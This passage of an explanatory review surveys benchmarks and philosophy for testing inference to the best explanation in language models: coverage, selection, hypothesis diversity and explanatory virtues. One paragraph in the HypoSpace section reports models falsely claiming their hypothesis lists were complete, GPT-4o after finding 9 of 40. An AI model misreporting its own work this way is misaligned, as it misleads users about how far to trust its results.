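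A model should keep its first answer if it is right, but the published scores imply that about 326 of the 400 first answers were wrong and that the models corrected roughly one in fifty of these. Changing answers often did not help Qwen-3.5-2B, which did so in 48 per cent of its episodes and never reached the right group. Some of these failures may reflect ignorance of the hacker groups rather than a reluctance to revise. Giving the models all the evidence at once would help to separate the two causes, as it did for VivaBench, but AbductionBench has no such run for AthenaBench.

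In the interactive tasks, the LLM judge labelled each question or action as relevant or irrelevant to the correct answer. The share labelled relevant fell as episodes went on, from 52 to 25 per cent for Gemini-3.8-Flash and from 37 to 18 per cent for GPT-5.6-Luna. The other models showed the same trend. Part of the fall occurs because only the longer episodes, which are often harder, have late steps.

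The model's first question helped predict whether its final answer would be correct. That question was relevant in 35 per cent of episodes, and the model answered correctly in 39.7 per cent of those, compared with 16.6 per cent of the rest. A good first question need not have caused the success, since a model that understands a case will probably both ask better questions and diagnose better. The relevance measure may also undervalue questions that rule out other diagnoses. A physician has good reason to order a test that could rule out a dangerous alternative, but a judge who knows the diagnosis might call it irrelevant.

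#### What accompanies errors in the written reasoning

Salimi and Doagoye Tehrani also had the judge rate the models' written steps. For three of the larger models, it rated 72 per cent of the steps helpful when the final answer was right and 19 per cent when it was wrong. The models were considering the correct hypothesis in 36 per cent of steps before right answers and 16 per cent before wrong ones. The judge knew the correct answer when rating the steps, so its ratings partly reflect whether the model succeeded.

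Ratings that did not depend on the answer differed less between right and wrong answers. Reasoning that led to right answers used 72 per cent of the evidence, against 61 per cent for wrong answers, and compared the candidate explanations more thoroughly. Whether the model argued from evidence to hypothesis or the other way round made almost no difference. Across all eight models, the earliest sign of failure was a claim that the model later contradicted without acknowledging the conflict. Such claims were more common in failed reasoning from the first steps onward. Around the middle, failed reasoning also contained more expressions of doubt and more changes of direction, so these did not usually mean that the model was about to correct itself.

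One *True Detective* case shows that a model's steps can give little support to its answer. A salesman sees a customer alive at 10:36 and later finds him stabbed in a fitting room. Ed Puckett had left the fitting room before 10:36, while Justin Tanner entered it at 10:45 and left the department at 11:04. GPT-5.6-Luna called Justin "a likely suspect", wrote that it needed to check the security footage, and then gave Ed as its answer. The judge rated three of its four steps as helpful, though none of them proved or ruled out a suspect.

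#### How far the results reach

Salimi and Doagoye Tehrani checked samples of the judge's verdicts by hand and adjusted its instructions, but they did not systematically measure how often the judge was right. This affects the free-text scores, the relevance figures and the ratings of written steps. Cost limited the interactive and passive episodes to one run each, so the results do not show how much a model's performance would vary across repeated runs of the same case.

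In those episodes, the experimenters also turned off the models' built-in reasoning, or set it to the minimum for Gemini-3.8-Flash, where it cannot be turned off. A model that reasons before each turn might revise more readily or ask better questions. Most of the eight models are small or built for speed, so their failures are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

### Which datasets still leave room

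The older everyday tests are close to their ceiling. Gemini-3.8-Flash scored 94 per cent on 50 records from single-choice ART, while people scored 91.4 per cent on the original test set. On e-CARE, GPT-5.4 scored 88 per cent and people scored 92 per cent. A score of 99.6 per cent on AbductionRules leaves almost nothing to measure. The same is true of DDXPlus when the tester provides a list of diagnoses and accepts any answer that ranks the right one in the top three.

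*True Detective* leaves models more room to improve, but its scores are harder to interpret. The best result in AbductionBench, 73.3 per cent, falls between the average visitor's 47 and the top solvers' 80 to 90, and models may have seen the puzzles in training, since they have been public for years. In MuSR, another set of murder mysteries, the best model that Salimi and colleagues tested scored 68 per cent, compared with 92.1 per cent for people.

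Interactive tests leave the most room for improvement. In AbductionBench, the best model scored 58 per cent on VivaBench. Cloud-OpsBench requires a model to use diagnostic tools to find both the type of fault in a cloud system and the faulty component. The best score on it was 10 per cent, and four of the eight models solved no cases.

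## Testing whether the right explanation is among the candidates

A model that writes its own list of explanations can choose the right one only if it is on the list. In 1989 Bas van Fraassen made this simple fact into an objection to IBE in general, warning that "our selection may well be the best of a bad lot". His argument has four steps:

1. IBE compares only the explanations that somebody has thought of.
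2. The comparison shows which of them is best, but not whether any of them is true.
3. IBE will therefore usually lead to the truth only if the true explanation is usually among those considered.
4. We have no reason to think it is, because we hardly ever consider every possible explanation and have no special gift for hitting on the true one.

If the mess in the kitchen came from a neighbour with a spare key who stopped in for breakfast, the tenant could compare the snack, the burglar and the joke correctly and still end up with a false belief. Lipton (1993), in *Is the Best Good Enough?*, likened this to believing that Jones will win the Olympics while knowing only that Jones is the fastest miler in Britain. The objection is only to the claim that people are good at generating candidate explanations, and they may still be excellent at selecting among them.

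The philosopher P. Kyle Stanford argued from the history of science that bad lots actually occur. This matters because any inference short of deduction can go wrong, so the mere possibility of a bad lot arguably proves little. In the nineteenth century, Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann each defended a different false theory of how parents pass traits to their offspring. As Dellsén points out, the chromosome theory arguably explains heredity better than any of them, but nobody formulated it until the early twentieth century. Stanford calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. His examples show that good scientists sometimes choose from bad lots, but they don't show how often, since a historian looking for failures will find them. We can measure how often language models do so by giving them many cases whose answers we already know.

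### Replies to the objection

Lipton replied that a complete list of explanations is unnecessary because we can compare a claim with its denial, such as "a house-mate had a snack" and "no house-mate had a snack". One of the two must be true, so a reliable judge who ranks the snack explanation higher has a reason to believe it outright. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the denial covers the neighbour, the burglar and everything nobody has thought of, so it predicts nothing definite about the crumbs and will rank low as an explanation even when it is true.

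Lipton's other reply appeals to background knowledge. Scientists use theories they already accept to judge how plausible a new theory is and to interpret the data. If most of those accepted theories were false, scientists would often rank a false theory above a true one. The accepted theories themselves ranked first in earlier comparisons of the same kind. So if scientists rank theories reliably, most of the accepted theories must be true, and the candidates in those earlier comparisons must usually have included the truth. Lipton concluded that we cannot accept that scientists rank theories reliably while denying that they reliably generate true candidates.

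Dellsén answers that a ranking can be reliable relative to what the scientist already believes, just as a logician can reason correctly from false premises. Given the geophysics they accepted, geologists were right to rank fixed continents above Alfred Wegener's drifting ones. They reversed the ranking in the late 1950s, after the geophysics had changed. In language models, ranking explanations and producing them are also somewhat separate abilities. The models in AbductionBench were much better at choosing explanations than at producing them, though differences in scoring account for part of that gap.

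Jonah Schupbach thinks the objection holds IBE to too high a standard for a rule of inference. As Dellsén's earlier paper *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* summarizes his argument, a rule doesn't have to guarantee that it is given good material, so failing to do so is not a fault in IBE. Deduction can also produce false conclusions from false premises, and nobody rejects it for that reason. This seems right about the rule, but it doesn't help a patient who wants to know whether to believe a diagnosis. It does give testers a reason to score the two stages separately, because a model that picks the best explanation from a bad lot has selected correctly.

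*There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations* (Davey, 2024) adds the missing requirement to the rule itself, so that people may use IBE only once they have justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations, which happens fairly late in an inquiry. A tenant who had not yet asked who else had a key could not yet use IBE. The remaining difficulty is explaining how anyone comes to have such beliefs.

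Kuipers and Dellsén propose the more modest conclusion that the best explanation is only better than its known rivals. This conclusion avoids the bad-lot objection but is often too weak to act on. In Lipton's example, a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug with serious side effects needs to know how likely it is to work, and knowing that it is more likely to work than the other drugs isn't enough.

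Lipton's condition that the best explanation must also be good enough might screen out bad lots. Dellsén doubts that a fixed threshold would help, because the scientists who accepted theories that later failed presumably thought those theories were good enough too. Dellsén's *Explanatory Consolidation* replaces the threshold with a gradual process. Evidence for the hypothesis builds up, which makes it less plausible that a rival could explain all of it equally well, while people keep trying and failing to think of a better explanation.

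This last proposal is the closest to being testable. A failed search for rivals is evidence for an explanation only if the searcher would probably have found a better one if it existed. If a model keeps returning to the same three ideas, fifty failed searches are very weak evidence. We therefore need to know how good the model is at finding the true explanation in cases where we already know it.

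### Splitting a score into coverage and selection

If each case has one true explanation and the model must answer from its own list, then

P(right answer) = P(truth in the set) × P(truth chosen | truth in the set)

The first factor is coverage, here meaning the share of cases in which the true explanation appears among the model's candidates. The second measures selection. An ordinary accuracy score gives only their product, so it can hide large differences between systems. In this invented example, two systems each get 36 of 100 cases right:

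| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with the truth on the list | 45 | 90 |
| Cases in which it chose the truth | 36 | 36 |
| Coverage | 45% | 90% |
| Selection when the truth was present | 80% | 40% |
| Score with the same lists and perfect selection | 45 | 90 |

System A usually chooses the true explanation when it has listed it, but it often fails to list it, which is the problem van Fraassen's objection describes. System B usually lists the true explanation but then chooses another. A physician who wanted a list of diagnoses to check would be better off with B, while one who already had a good list and wanted help choosing from it would probably prefer A. A's advantage is uncertain because its 80 per cent comes only from the cases in which it listed the true explanation, and these may have been the easy ones. To find out, a tester can add the true explanation to the other 55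 lists and see how often A chooses it.

Coverage also depends on the length of the list. A model that listed every disease in a textbook would have excellent coverage but be useless, so a fair comparison allows each system the same number of candidates. List length also affects the score expected from guessing. With five candidates per case, choosing at random from these lists would get 9 cases right for A and 18 for B. Both systems choose better than chance, though B's result is less impressive.

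We can use the formula only when we know the true explanation. In many scientific problems, several explanations fit the evidence, so it is useful to measure coverage as the share of these valid explanations that appear among the model's candidates. To do this, we need to know how many valid explanations there are.

### HypoSpace: counting every valid explanation

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HypoSpace*, built three kinds of problem small enough for a program to list every valid answer:

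- **Causal graphs.** The model learns which nodes of a network respond when an experimenter disturbs one of them, and proposes arrows between the nodes that would produce those responses.
- **Block structures.** The model sees a grid from above and proposes what stands on it, with no block floating in the air.
- **Genetic rules.** The model sees whether two parents and their offspring have a trait, and proposes a rule built from "and", "or" and "not" that would give this result.

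In the block problems, suppose three squares look occupied from above and stacks can be up to three blocks high. Each square then has three possible heights, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 valid structures.

Chen and colleagues usually asked the model for as many proposals as there were valid hypotheses, and their task definitions give the model its own earlier proposals. They calculated three figures. *Validity* is the share of proposals that fit the observations. *Uniqueness* is the share of proposals, valid or not, that do not repeat an earlier one. *Recovery* is the share of all valid hypotheses that the model found, which is coverage in the second sense.

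| Problem | Model | Validity | Uniqueness | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, 27 valid structures | GPT-5 | 100% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Blocks, 125 valid structures | GPT-5 | 100% | 75.2% | 75.2% |
| Causal graphs, 160 valid graphs | GPT-5 | 100% | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| Causal graphs, 160 valid graphs | Grok-4 | 100% | 57.7% | 57.7% |
| Genetic rules, hardest level | GPT-5 | 65.1% | 49.9% | 48.0% |
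| Genetic rules, hardest level | GPT-4o | 68.1% | 21.1% | 14.1% |

On the hardest genetic problems, GPT-4o and GPT-5 were about equally likely to give a valid rule, but GPT-5 found more than three times as many of the rules, a difference that a single-answer test would not have shown.

On the larger block and graph problems, all three models tested (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4) gave only valid answers but found between 58 and 79 per cent of the possibilities. Chen and colleagues attribute the shortfall to a tendency to return to a few favourite answers. But a program that drew valid hypotheses at random, with no favourites and with repeats allowed, would find only about 63 per cent in the same number of draws, so the shortfall is weaker evidence for that explanation than it may seem. The results do show that the models lost track of what they had already proposed. GPT-5 almost never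 repeated itself when there were 27 structures to find, but about a quarter of its proposals were repeats when there were 125.

The genetic problems give clearer evidence that models favour certain explanations, in this case short rules. At the hardest level, no model found any valid rule with four or five operators (uses of "and", "or" or "not"), while GPT-5 found 68 per cent of the rules with three or fewer. When Chen and colleagues asked for rules of a stated length, Grok-4 found 17.2 per cent of the long ones, up from none. The share of all valid rules found rose for four of the seven models, but DeepSeek-R1's share fell from 25.6 to 6.4 per cent.

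How much this neglect of long rules matters depends on what counts as a different explanation. HypoSpace merges rules that differ only in trivial ways, such as the order of the parents, but it counts "the mother has the trait" and "the mother has the trait, or both parents do" as two hypotheses, although they make the same prediction for every possible family. Two parents who each either have the trait or don't can be combined in four ways, so only 16 rules differ in what they predict. One observation cuts these to eight. Yet one HypoSpace problem has a single observation and 40 valid hypotheses, so most of the 40 must be longer versions of others. IBE favours simpler explanations, so by its standards it is reasonable for a model to offer the short version and leave out the long one. If the two versions described different biological mechanisms, leaving one out would be a more serious fault.

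The models' reports about their own searches are harder to defend. On that problem, GPT-4o stopped after finding 9 of the 40 possibilities, reporting that it had covered them all. Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped at 23 and Grok-4 at 22, both reporting that they had given enough. A user would have learned little by asking any of the three whether its list was complete.

Sampling more proposals did not reliably improve recovery. On the hardest genetic problems, tripling the number of proposals lowered recovery from 14.0 to 12.6 per cent for GPT-4o and by 9.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but raised it by 1.8 points for Claude Opus 4. Adding proposals to a list cannot remove hypotheses from it, so the falls must reflect differences between runs. Changing the temperature had no consistent effect either.

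Chen and colleagues also tried the method on real data about six yeast genes. GPT-5 and Grok-4 found every consistent hypothesis, while GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Llama 3.3 found none. All the models in the study date from 2024 or 2025, so the scores are probably out of date, but the method is still useful because testers can make the problems larger whenever models begin to find every consistent hypothesis.

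### GEAR: scoring a set without an answer key

Nobody can list every valid explanation outside small artificial worlds, so *GEAR* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) scores a set of hypotheses without an answer key. Each hypothesis is a small program that turns an input into an output. Suppose the inputs 1, 10 and 100 all give 1. The rule could be to reverse the digits, to divide the number by itself, or to always give 1. All three rules fit these observations, but the first turns 12 into 21, while the other two turn it into 1.

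GEAR measures three things:

- **Consistency:** whether a hypothesis reproduces every observation.
- **Generalizability:** the share of a fixed pool of new inputs for which it makes a prediction. Dividing a number by itself gives no prediction for 0, so that rule scores slightly lower than "always 1" if the pool contains 0.
- **Diversity:** how much the consistent hypotheses disagree about the pool.

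He and colleagues calculate diversity in two ways. If P₁ and P₂ are the sets of input-and-prediction pairs that two hypotheses produce, and S is the pool of inputs, then

γ = |P₁ ∪ P₂| / |S|

β = 1 − |P₁ ∩ P₂| / |P₁ ∪ P₂|

Here γ is the average number of different predictions per input, and β is the fraction of the two hypotheses' combined predictions that they do not share. For larger sets, γ uses the union of all the hypotheses' predictions, and β is the average over all pairs. For example, one hypothesis might predict 1, 2 and 3 for the inputs 0, 1 and 2, while the other predicts 1, 2 and 2. Together they make four different predictions for three inputs, so γ is 4/3. They share two of the four, so β is 1/2. The short and long versions of the rule about the mother would have a β of zero because they never disagree, so HypoSpace and GEAR can give opposite results for the same list.

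He and colleagues gave nine models 1,500 problems from four existing puzzle collections. They asked for one new hypothesis at a time and stopped when a model had produced three bad ones. A hypothesis was bad if it would not run, contradicted an observation, or matched earlier hypotheses on at least 80 per cent of predictions. Of the 50,340 hypotheses the models produced, 17,835 were consistent with the observations, 28,159 contradicted at least one, and 4,346 did not follow the required format.

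The stopping rule understates the models' performance because every run had to end with three bad hypotheses. Nine models each attempted 1,500 problems, so the 13,500 runs produced 40,500 bad hypotheses. The remaining 9,800 or so were both consistent and new, but that is still a poor result, at roughly three for every four runs. However, most of the models were small or already old in 2025, and the two that OpenAI had trained to reason at length, o1 and o4-mini, did much better than the rest. Among the open models, size made little difference to diversity, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 had a lower β than two models with 7 and 9 billion parameters.

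He and colleagues use their results to criticize tests with a single accepted answer. They took hypotheses that fitted the first observations and checked them against up to four more. Some hypotheses fitted these too, but still gave different predictions for other inputs. They estimate that scoring by a single answer marks about 80 per cent of equally plausible hypotheses as wrong. A hypothesis that contradicts a later observation is false, and a tester may mark it so. But it was reasonable to propose at the time, so a test of generation shouldn't penalize the model for proposing it.

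To test whether diversity makes a set of hypotheses more likely to include the truth, He and colleagues compared pairs of consistent hypotheses by how much each widened the set's range of predictions. In most settings, the hypothesis with the higher combined score for diversity and generalizability was more likely to fit the hidden observations, although this advantage shrank as the number of hidden observations grew. The result modestly supports asking models to vary their answers, but diversity doesn't show that a set includes the true explanation, because hypotheses can differ widely and all be false.

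### Estimating what a model has not yet said

A tester without an answer key can at least estimate whether a model has run out of ideas. Suppose we ask a model fifty times, with the same prompt, what happened in the kitchen. It says that a house-mate had a snack 30 times, blames a practical joke 8 times and a burglar 6 times, and gives six other explanations once each. The estimated chance that the next answer will be one we haven't yet seen is the number of explanations seen exactly once, divided by the number of samples:

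6 / 50 = 12%

This is the Good–Turing estimator, which *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines as the fraction of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once. If we set aside one of the fifty answers at random, the chance that none of the other 49 contains the same explanation is six in fifty. The next answer is in much the same position, so it has about the same chance of giving a new explanation. Using the observed frequencies as probabilities would give the wrong result because, as *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains, they add up to 100 per cent and leave no probability for unseen explanations.

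The estimate assumes that the answers are independent, so it doesn't apply if the model sees its earlier answers, as it does in HypoSpace. It also depends on which answers we count as the same explanation. If a grader treats "a neighbour came in" and "someone with a spare key came in" as different explanations, the number of one-off answers rises and the model appears to have more explanations it hasn't yet given.

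Fifty samples give only a rough figure for the unseen share. According to a bound cited in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, the probability that this share exceeds its expected value by ε or more is at most e^(−ε²n) for n samples. For an excess of ten percentage points (ε = 0.1), the upper limit is about 61 per cent with 50 samples and less than one in 20,000 with 1,000 samples.

More importantly, the 12 per cent reflects only how the model tends to answer. The new answer could be the neighbour, but it could equally be a sleepwalking ghost. A low estimate also doesn't mean that the list is complete. A model that answered "snack" all fifty times would get an estimate of zero, even if the neighbour had eaten the breakfast. Fifty biologists polled in 1880 might all have named published theories of heredity, which would have put the estimate close to zero even though the chromosome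 theory was missing.

Chen and colleagues' analysis of sampling makes the limit exact. If a model gives a certain hypothesis with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

A hypothesis that the model gives once in a thousand attempts has about a 5 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 50 samples and a 63 per cent chance in 1,000. Its absence from 50 samples therefore doesn't show whether the model produces it rarely or never. More sampling will eventually find a rare hypothesis, but not explanations that the model cannot produce under that prompt. To find those, we need cases whose answers we know, a different prompt, or candidates from other models and from people.

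### Taking the true answer away

A model that can't produce the true explanation might still detect that none of its candidates is good enough. This can be tested by removing the true explanation from a set of options and adding "none of these". The test also needs a version that keeps the true explanation, because otherwise a model that always answered "none of these" would get full marks.

*Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) uses both versions with models that read images as well as text. When "none of the above" was added to four options that included the right one, the accuracy of one model, InternVL 2.5-8B, fell from 61.4 to 55.7 per cent on a set of image questions, because it sometimes rejected the correct answer. Performance fell sharply when the right option was missing.

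Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, ran a more careful version on 1,118 mathematics questions with ten options each. They removed the correct option and told the models to abstain if no remaining option was valid. To make sure that a wrong choice did not simply reflect ignorance, they also looked separately at the questions that a model had answered correctly in all its runs while the right option was there. On those questions, these shares of responses chose a wrong option instead of abstaining:

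| Model | Chose a wrong option |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 | 10.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 45.5% |

Each row covers only the questions that model had solved, so the questions differ slightly between rows and small differences in rank mean little. Most of these models usually detected that the correct answer was missing, but even the best chose a wrong option about one time in eleven.

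The instructions mattered a great deal. When Kim and Jung told Gemini 3.0 Flash about the penalty for wrong answers but not that all the options might be invalid, its rate rose from 9.1 to 31.2 per cent. Users who give a model a list with no valid option will seldom think to warn it of that possibility.

The models do not appear to have based their decision to choose an option on the odds of being right. A correct answer earned 4 points, a wrong one lost 1 and abstaining earned nothing, so choosing made sense if a model gave some option more than a 20 per cent chance of being right. A model that allowed for an error in its own algebra might well do so. But when Kim and Jung varied the penalty from half a point to two points, which moved the break-even chance from 11 to 33 per cent, the models' behaviour hardly changed.

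This test is probably easier in mathematics, because a model can calculate the answer and see that it is missing from the options, which it can't do for a question like who left the crumbs. On 340 questions from a wider range of subjects, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option in 42.2 per cent of responses to questions it had reliably solved. These questions also had fewer options, so the change of subject may not fully explain the higher rate.

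Fewer results are available for explanations themselves. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 12*, describe a public competition in which systems read about 20 news articles on a topic and identify the direct causes of an event from four options. Some of the 2,831 questions include the option "None of the others are correct causes", which the organizers added to test whether systems would abstain. A fully correct answer earns one point, an incomplete answer earns half a point, and an answer with any wrong choice earns zero. The winning system scored 0.95 out of 1. Cao and colleagues give no separate figure for the questions on which "none" was correct, so a system could have failed many of them and still done well overall. Teams also had 1,819 training questions from which a system could learn how often "none" was the answer, and what it learned might not carry over to other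 problems.

Another reason to expect trouble with explanations is the problem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy found in Lipton's reply. "None of these" explains nothing and has no scope, mechanism or precision, so a model that simply picked the loveliest option would never pick it. To choose it correctly, the model has to judge each of the other options against a standard and reject them all. A tester can also ask a model that has rejected the whole list to write its own explanation. If the model then names the neighbour with the spare key, it has escaped the bad lot, but if it goes back to the burglar, it has only learned when to answer "none".

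## Testing whether models prefer explanations for the right qualities

A model that has the true explanation on its list may still pick it for a bad reason, for example because it came first or sounded familiar. IBE requires the model to pick it for its explanatory virtues, such as simplicity, scope and coherence. To test for this, we need a way to measure each virtue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that simplicity and coherence now have exact definitions, and that psychologists have found people using both when they judge explanations. This is its reply to the philosopher Ronald Giere, who claimed that the virtues have no real content and that scientists use them only as rhetoric.

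The definitions of simplicity give different results, however. Compare "a house-mate had a snack" with "a house-mate missed dinner, woke up hungry and had a snack". If we count all the causes, the first is simpler because it has one and the second has three. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* instead counts only the causes that an explanation leaves unexplained. The two stories then tie, because the missed dinner explains the hunger and the hunger explains the snack. The longer story also describes more of the mechanism, which is itself a virtue, so a test that rewards the shorter one may be rewarding the worse explanation.

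*Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* reviews further definitions of simplicity from statistics and computer science. Some count a theory's adjustable parameters, and others measure the length of the shortest program that would produce the data. *Co-Linguistics* (2026) recommends the length of a theory in a formal language as a first approximation to its simplicity, but adds that the result depends on the language. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes the same point about equations. For example, the equation of a circle is r = 1 in polar coordinates and x² + y² = 1 in Cartesian coordinates.

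It is also unclear when simplicity is a sign of truth. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* sets out the usual Bayesian argument, which is that a flexible theory spreads its probability over many possible observations. Suppose one theory allows four equally likely states of the kitchen table and another allows a hundred. A state that both allow has a probability of 25 per cent under the first theory and 1 per cent under the second, so observing it favours the first by 25 to 1. But this argument supports theories that make narrow predictions, which are not necessarily the short ones. For example, "Someone was in the kitchen" is very short but allows almost any mess.

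### IBE-Eval: scoring explanations by their virtues

In *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*, Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024) made what they believe was the first attempt to score models' explanations automatically by criteria taken from IBE. Their system, IBE-Eval, works on questions with two possible causes or effects. A language model explains each option in a chain of if-then steps and states the assumptions behind them. Other programs then score both explanations, and IBE-Eval picks the option whose explanation scores higher.

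Suppose the question is why there are crumbs on the table. The model might argue for a hungry house-mate in two steps: if a house-mate is hungry in the night, the house-mate makes toast, and if the house-mate makes toast, there are crumbs on the table. For a burglar in the kitchen it might need four: the burglar sees bread, might then feel hunger, makes toast and leaves crumbs. IBE-Eval would compare the two on these features:

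- **Consistency.** GPT-3.5 translates the steps into a formal language, and a theorem prover checks whether the conclusion follows. Both stories would pass.
- **Parsimony, by proof depth.** This is the number of steps the proof needs: two for the house-mate and four for the burglar.
- **Parsimony, by new concepts.** This is the number of nouns in the explanation that don't appear in the question or the option. The house-mate story adds only "toast", while the burglar story adds "bread", "hunger" and "toast".
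- **Coherence.** A model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another scores each step, and IBE-Eval takes the average. The step from seeing bread to feeling hunger would probably score low.
- **Hedging.** Another trained model measures how certain the wording is. The word "might" would count against the burglar.

In IBE-Eval, coherence means that each step of an explanation follows from the one before. Philosophers usually use the word to mean that an explanation fits what we already know, which IBE-Eval doesn't check.

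Dalal and colleagues fitted the weight of each feature to a small set of questions with known answers. They then tested explanations written by GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models on two collections of everyday questions, COPA and e-CARE. The table gives the percentage of questions each method answered correctly; guessing would score 50 per cent. The last column averages over all three models and both collections.

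| Method of choosing | GPT-3.5 on COPA | GPT-3.5 on e-CARE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency alone | 51% | 54% | 53% |
| Proof depth alone | 67% | 66% | 60% |
| New concepts alone | 67% | 66% | 61% |
| Coherence alone | 66% | 56% | 60% |
| Hedging alone | 70% | 59% | 62% |
| All features together | 77% | 74% | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 59% | 43% | 54% |
| People | 95% | 90% | 93% |

Consistency barely helped to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because the models could construct a valid argument for a wrong answer about as often as for a right one. However, explanations of wrong answers had on average 6 per cent more steps and 10 per cent more new concepts.

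Hedging was the best single feature by a small margin, but it isn't an explanatory virtue. Words like "might" reflect the model's own doubt about the answer. Hedging adds only one to four points to what the other features achieve together, so the method depends little on it. A larger worry is the gap between IBE-Eval and people choosing between the same pairs of explanations. IBE-Eval does not check facts, so it can choose a well-constructed explanation with a false premise. These people were the paper's own authors, and they could reject such an explanation because they knew it was false.

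These results do not show that the models chose answers for the virtues of their explanations. In IBE-Eval, a regression selects the answer, and its weights reflect which features are associated with correct answers. The models may have recognised the right answer first, perhaps from memory, and then defended it more briefly and confidently. In that case, the explanation would be simpler because the model already preferred the answer. Lipton raised the same kind of doubt about people.

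### INABHYD: economy in invented worlds

*Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) tests whether models find economical explanations when they can't rely on memory. Each problem in its dataset, INABHYD, describes a hierarchy of invented kinds, leaves out some facts and adds observations for the model to explain. In one of the simplest problems, Amy, Pamela and Jerry are all dalpists, and all three are rainy. The intended explanation is that dalpists are rainy.

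Sun and Saparov measure three things. *Weak accuracy* is the share of problems in which the model's hypotheses explain every observation. *Strong accuracy* is the share in which they exactly match the missing facts. The third measure, *quality*, gives partial credit for economy. If H is the model's set of hypotheses, H* is the set of missing facts, and n(h) is the number of times the proofs of the observations use h as a premise, then

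q(H) = [Σ n(h) / |H|] / [Σ n(h*) / |H*|]

provided that H explains all the observations. Otherwise the quality is zero. The top line is the average number of uses per hypothesis in the model's set, and the bottom line is the same average for the missing facts.

The worked example uses real animals. The missing facts are that Fae is a tiger, that all mammals are hairy and that all rodents are mammals. The proofs use each fact three times, for nine uses and an average of three. A model proposes five hypotheses. It gets the first two right, replaces the claim about rodents with separate claims about rats and squirrels, and adds an unnecessary claim that all cats are hairy. The proofs use these five hypotheses 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 10 times, an average of two. The quality is the ratio of the two averages, 2/3, or 0.67. The formula combines simplicity with scope, since a hypothesis scores well by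 explaining many observations.

Weak accuracy alone would be a poor test, because a model could get full marks by copying out the observations, each of which trivially explains itself. In the dalpist problem, copying would replace one hypothesis used three times with three used once each, for a quality of 1/3. Sun and Saparov found that models sometimes did repeat observations. Models also reversed relationships (proposing that all mammals are cats), added hypotheses that followed from others, and mentioned things that were not in the problem.

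When a problem had one missing fact and a tree of height one, all the models scored above 80 per cent on both kinds of accuracy. Problems with several missing facts were much harder. At height two, accuracy was below 50 per cent for every model except GPT-4o, although the average number of missing facts had risen only from 3.0 to 3.5. At height four, problems averaged about 47 background statements, 20 observations and between six and seven missing facts. Every model still explained all the observations at least 20 per cent of the time, but quality and strong accuracy were extremely low.

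GPT-5.4 and o3, which OpenAI trained to reason at length, did better than Llama 3 70B on all three measures. In the smaller trees, weak accuracy was often close to 100 per cent. For these models too, strong accuracy was clearly lower than weak accuracy and fell faster as the trees grew. Eight worked examples helped in the taller trees if they came from trees of the same height, but examples from the simplest trees made little difference.

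A low quality score could mean that a model prefers wordy explanations, or that it never found the concise one. INABHYD can't distinguish between these because the model has to generate the hypotheses itself. HypoSpace seemed to show the opposite, since the models there found short rules and missed the long ones. The two results are compatible because a model can keep each hypothesis short and still use too many.

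Sun and Saparov's check on their formula suggests a way to separate the two. They gave three annotators 100 problems with three candidate explanations each, and the explanation the formula ranked highest matched the majority choice 79 per cent of the time. The instructions told the annotators to prefer concise hypotheses, so this agreement supports the formula less than it seems to. But a tester could give a model the same choices. If the model picked the economical set of hypotheses when shown one, its problem would be in generating such sets.

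The test also can't detect whether a model favors simplicity too strongly, because Sun and Saparov construct each problem so that the correct answer, the missing facts, is always the simplest explanation. Testing whether a model gives simplicity the right weight also requires cases in which the simpler explanation is less probable.

### Pairs that differ in one feature

Offering a model two explanations that differ in only one feature is the most direct way to find out what its choice depends on. To isolate simplicity, for example, both explanations should account for the same evidence and be equally probable, but one should need fewer causes.

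Length and position are the hardest things to keep equal. An explanation with one cause usually takes fewer words than one with two, so a model that liked short answers would seem to like simple ones. The tester can add neutral words to either explanation, and can present each pair in both orders. This gives four versions of every pair. Suppose a model picks the simpler explanation this often:

| | Simpler explanation first | Simpler explanation second |
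|---|---|---|
| Simpler explanation is shorter | 90% | 70% |
| Simpler explanation is longer | 70% | 50% |

A tester who used only the first version would report a 90 per cent preference for simplicity. These invented figures average 70 per cent over all four versions, so the model leans towards simplicity. But putting an explanation first changes the result by 20 points, and so does making it the shorter of the two.

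*In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) avoids the problem of wording by never presenting the explanations. GPT-4 saw strings of five binary digits, each labelled 0 or 1. In some prompts, two rules fitted every example: the label copies the first digit, or it is the majority digit among the second, fourth and fifth. GPT-4 then had to label a new string on which the rules disagree, such as 10110, which is 1 under the first rule and 0 under the second. Across 50 prompts, its answers matched the simpler rule, copying the first digit. When the examples fitted only the majority rule, it used that one. GPT-4 therefore preferred the simpler rule only when both rules fitted the evidence, as IBE requires. But copying a digit is probably also more familiar than finding a majority, and the experiment doesn't separate familiarity from simplicity.

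### Simplicity against probability

Psychologists have used matched explanations for decades, and their results give a human baseline. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) asked students to diagnose Treda, an alien with sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome causes both symptoms, Morad's disease causes only the sore minttels, and a Humel infection causes only the spots. When asked for the most satisfying explanation, 96 per cent chose Tritchet's syndrome over the other two diseases together.

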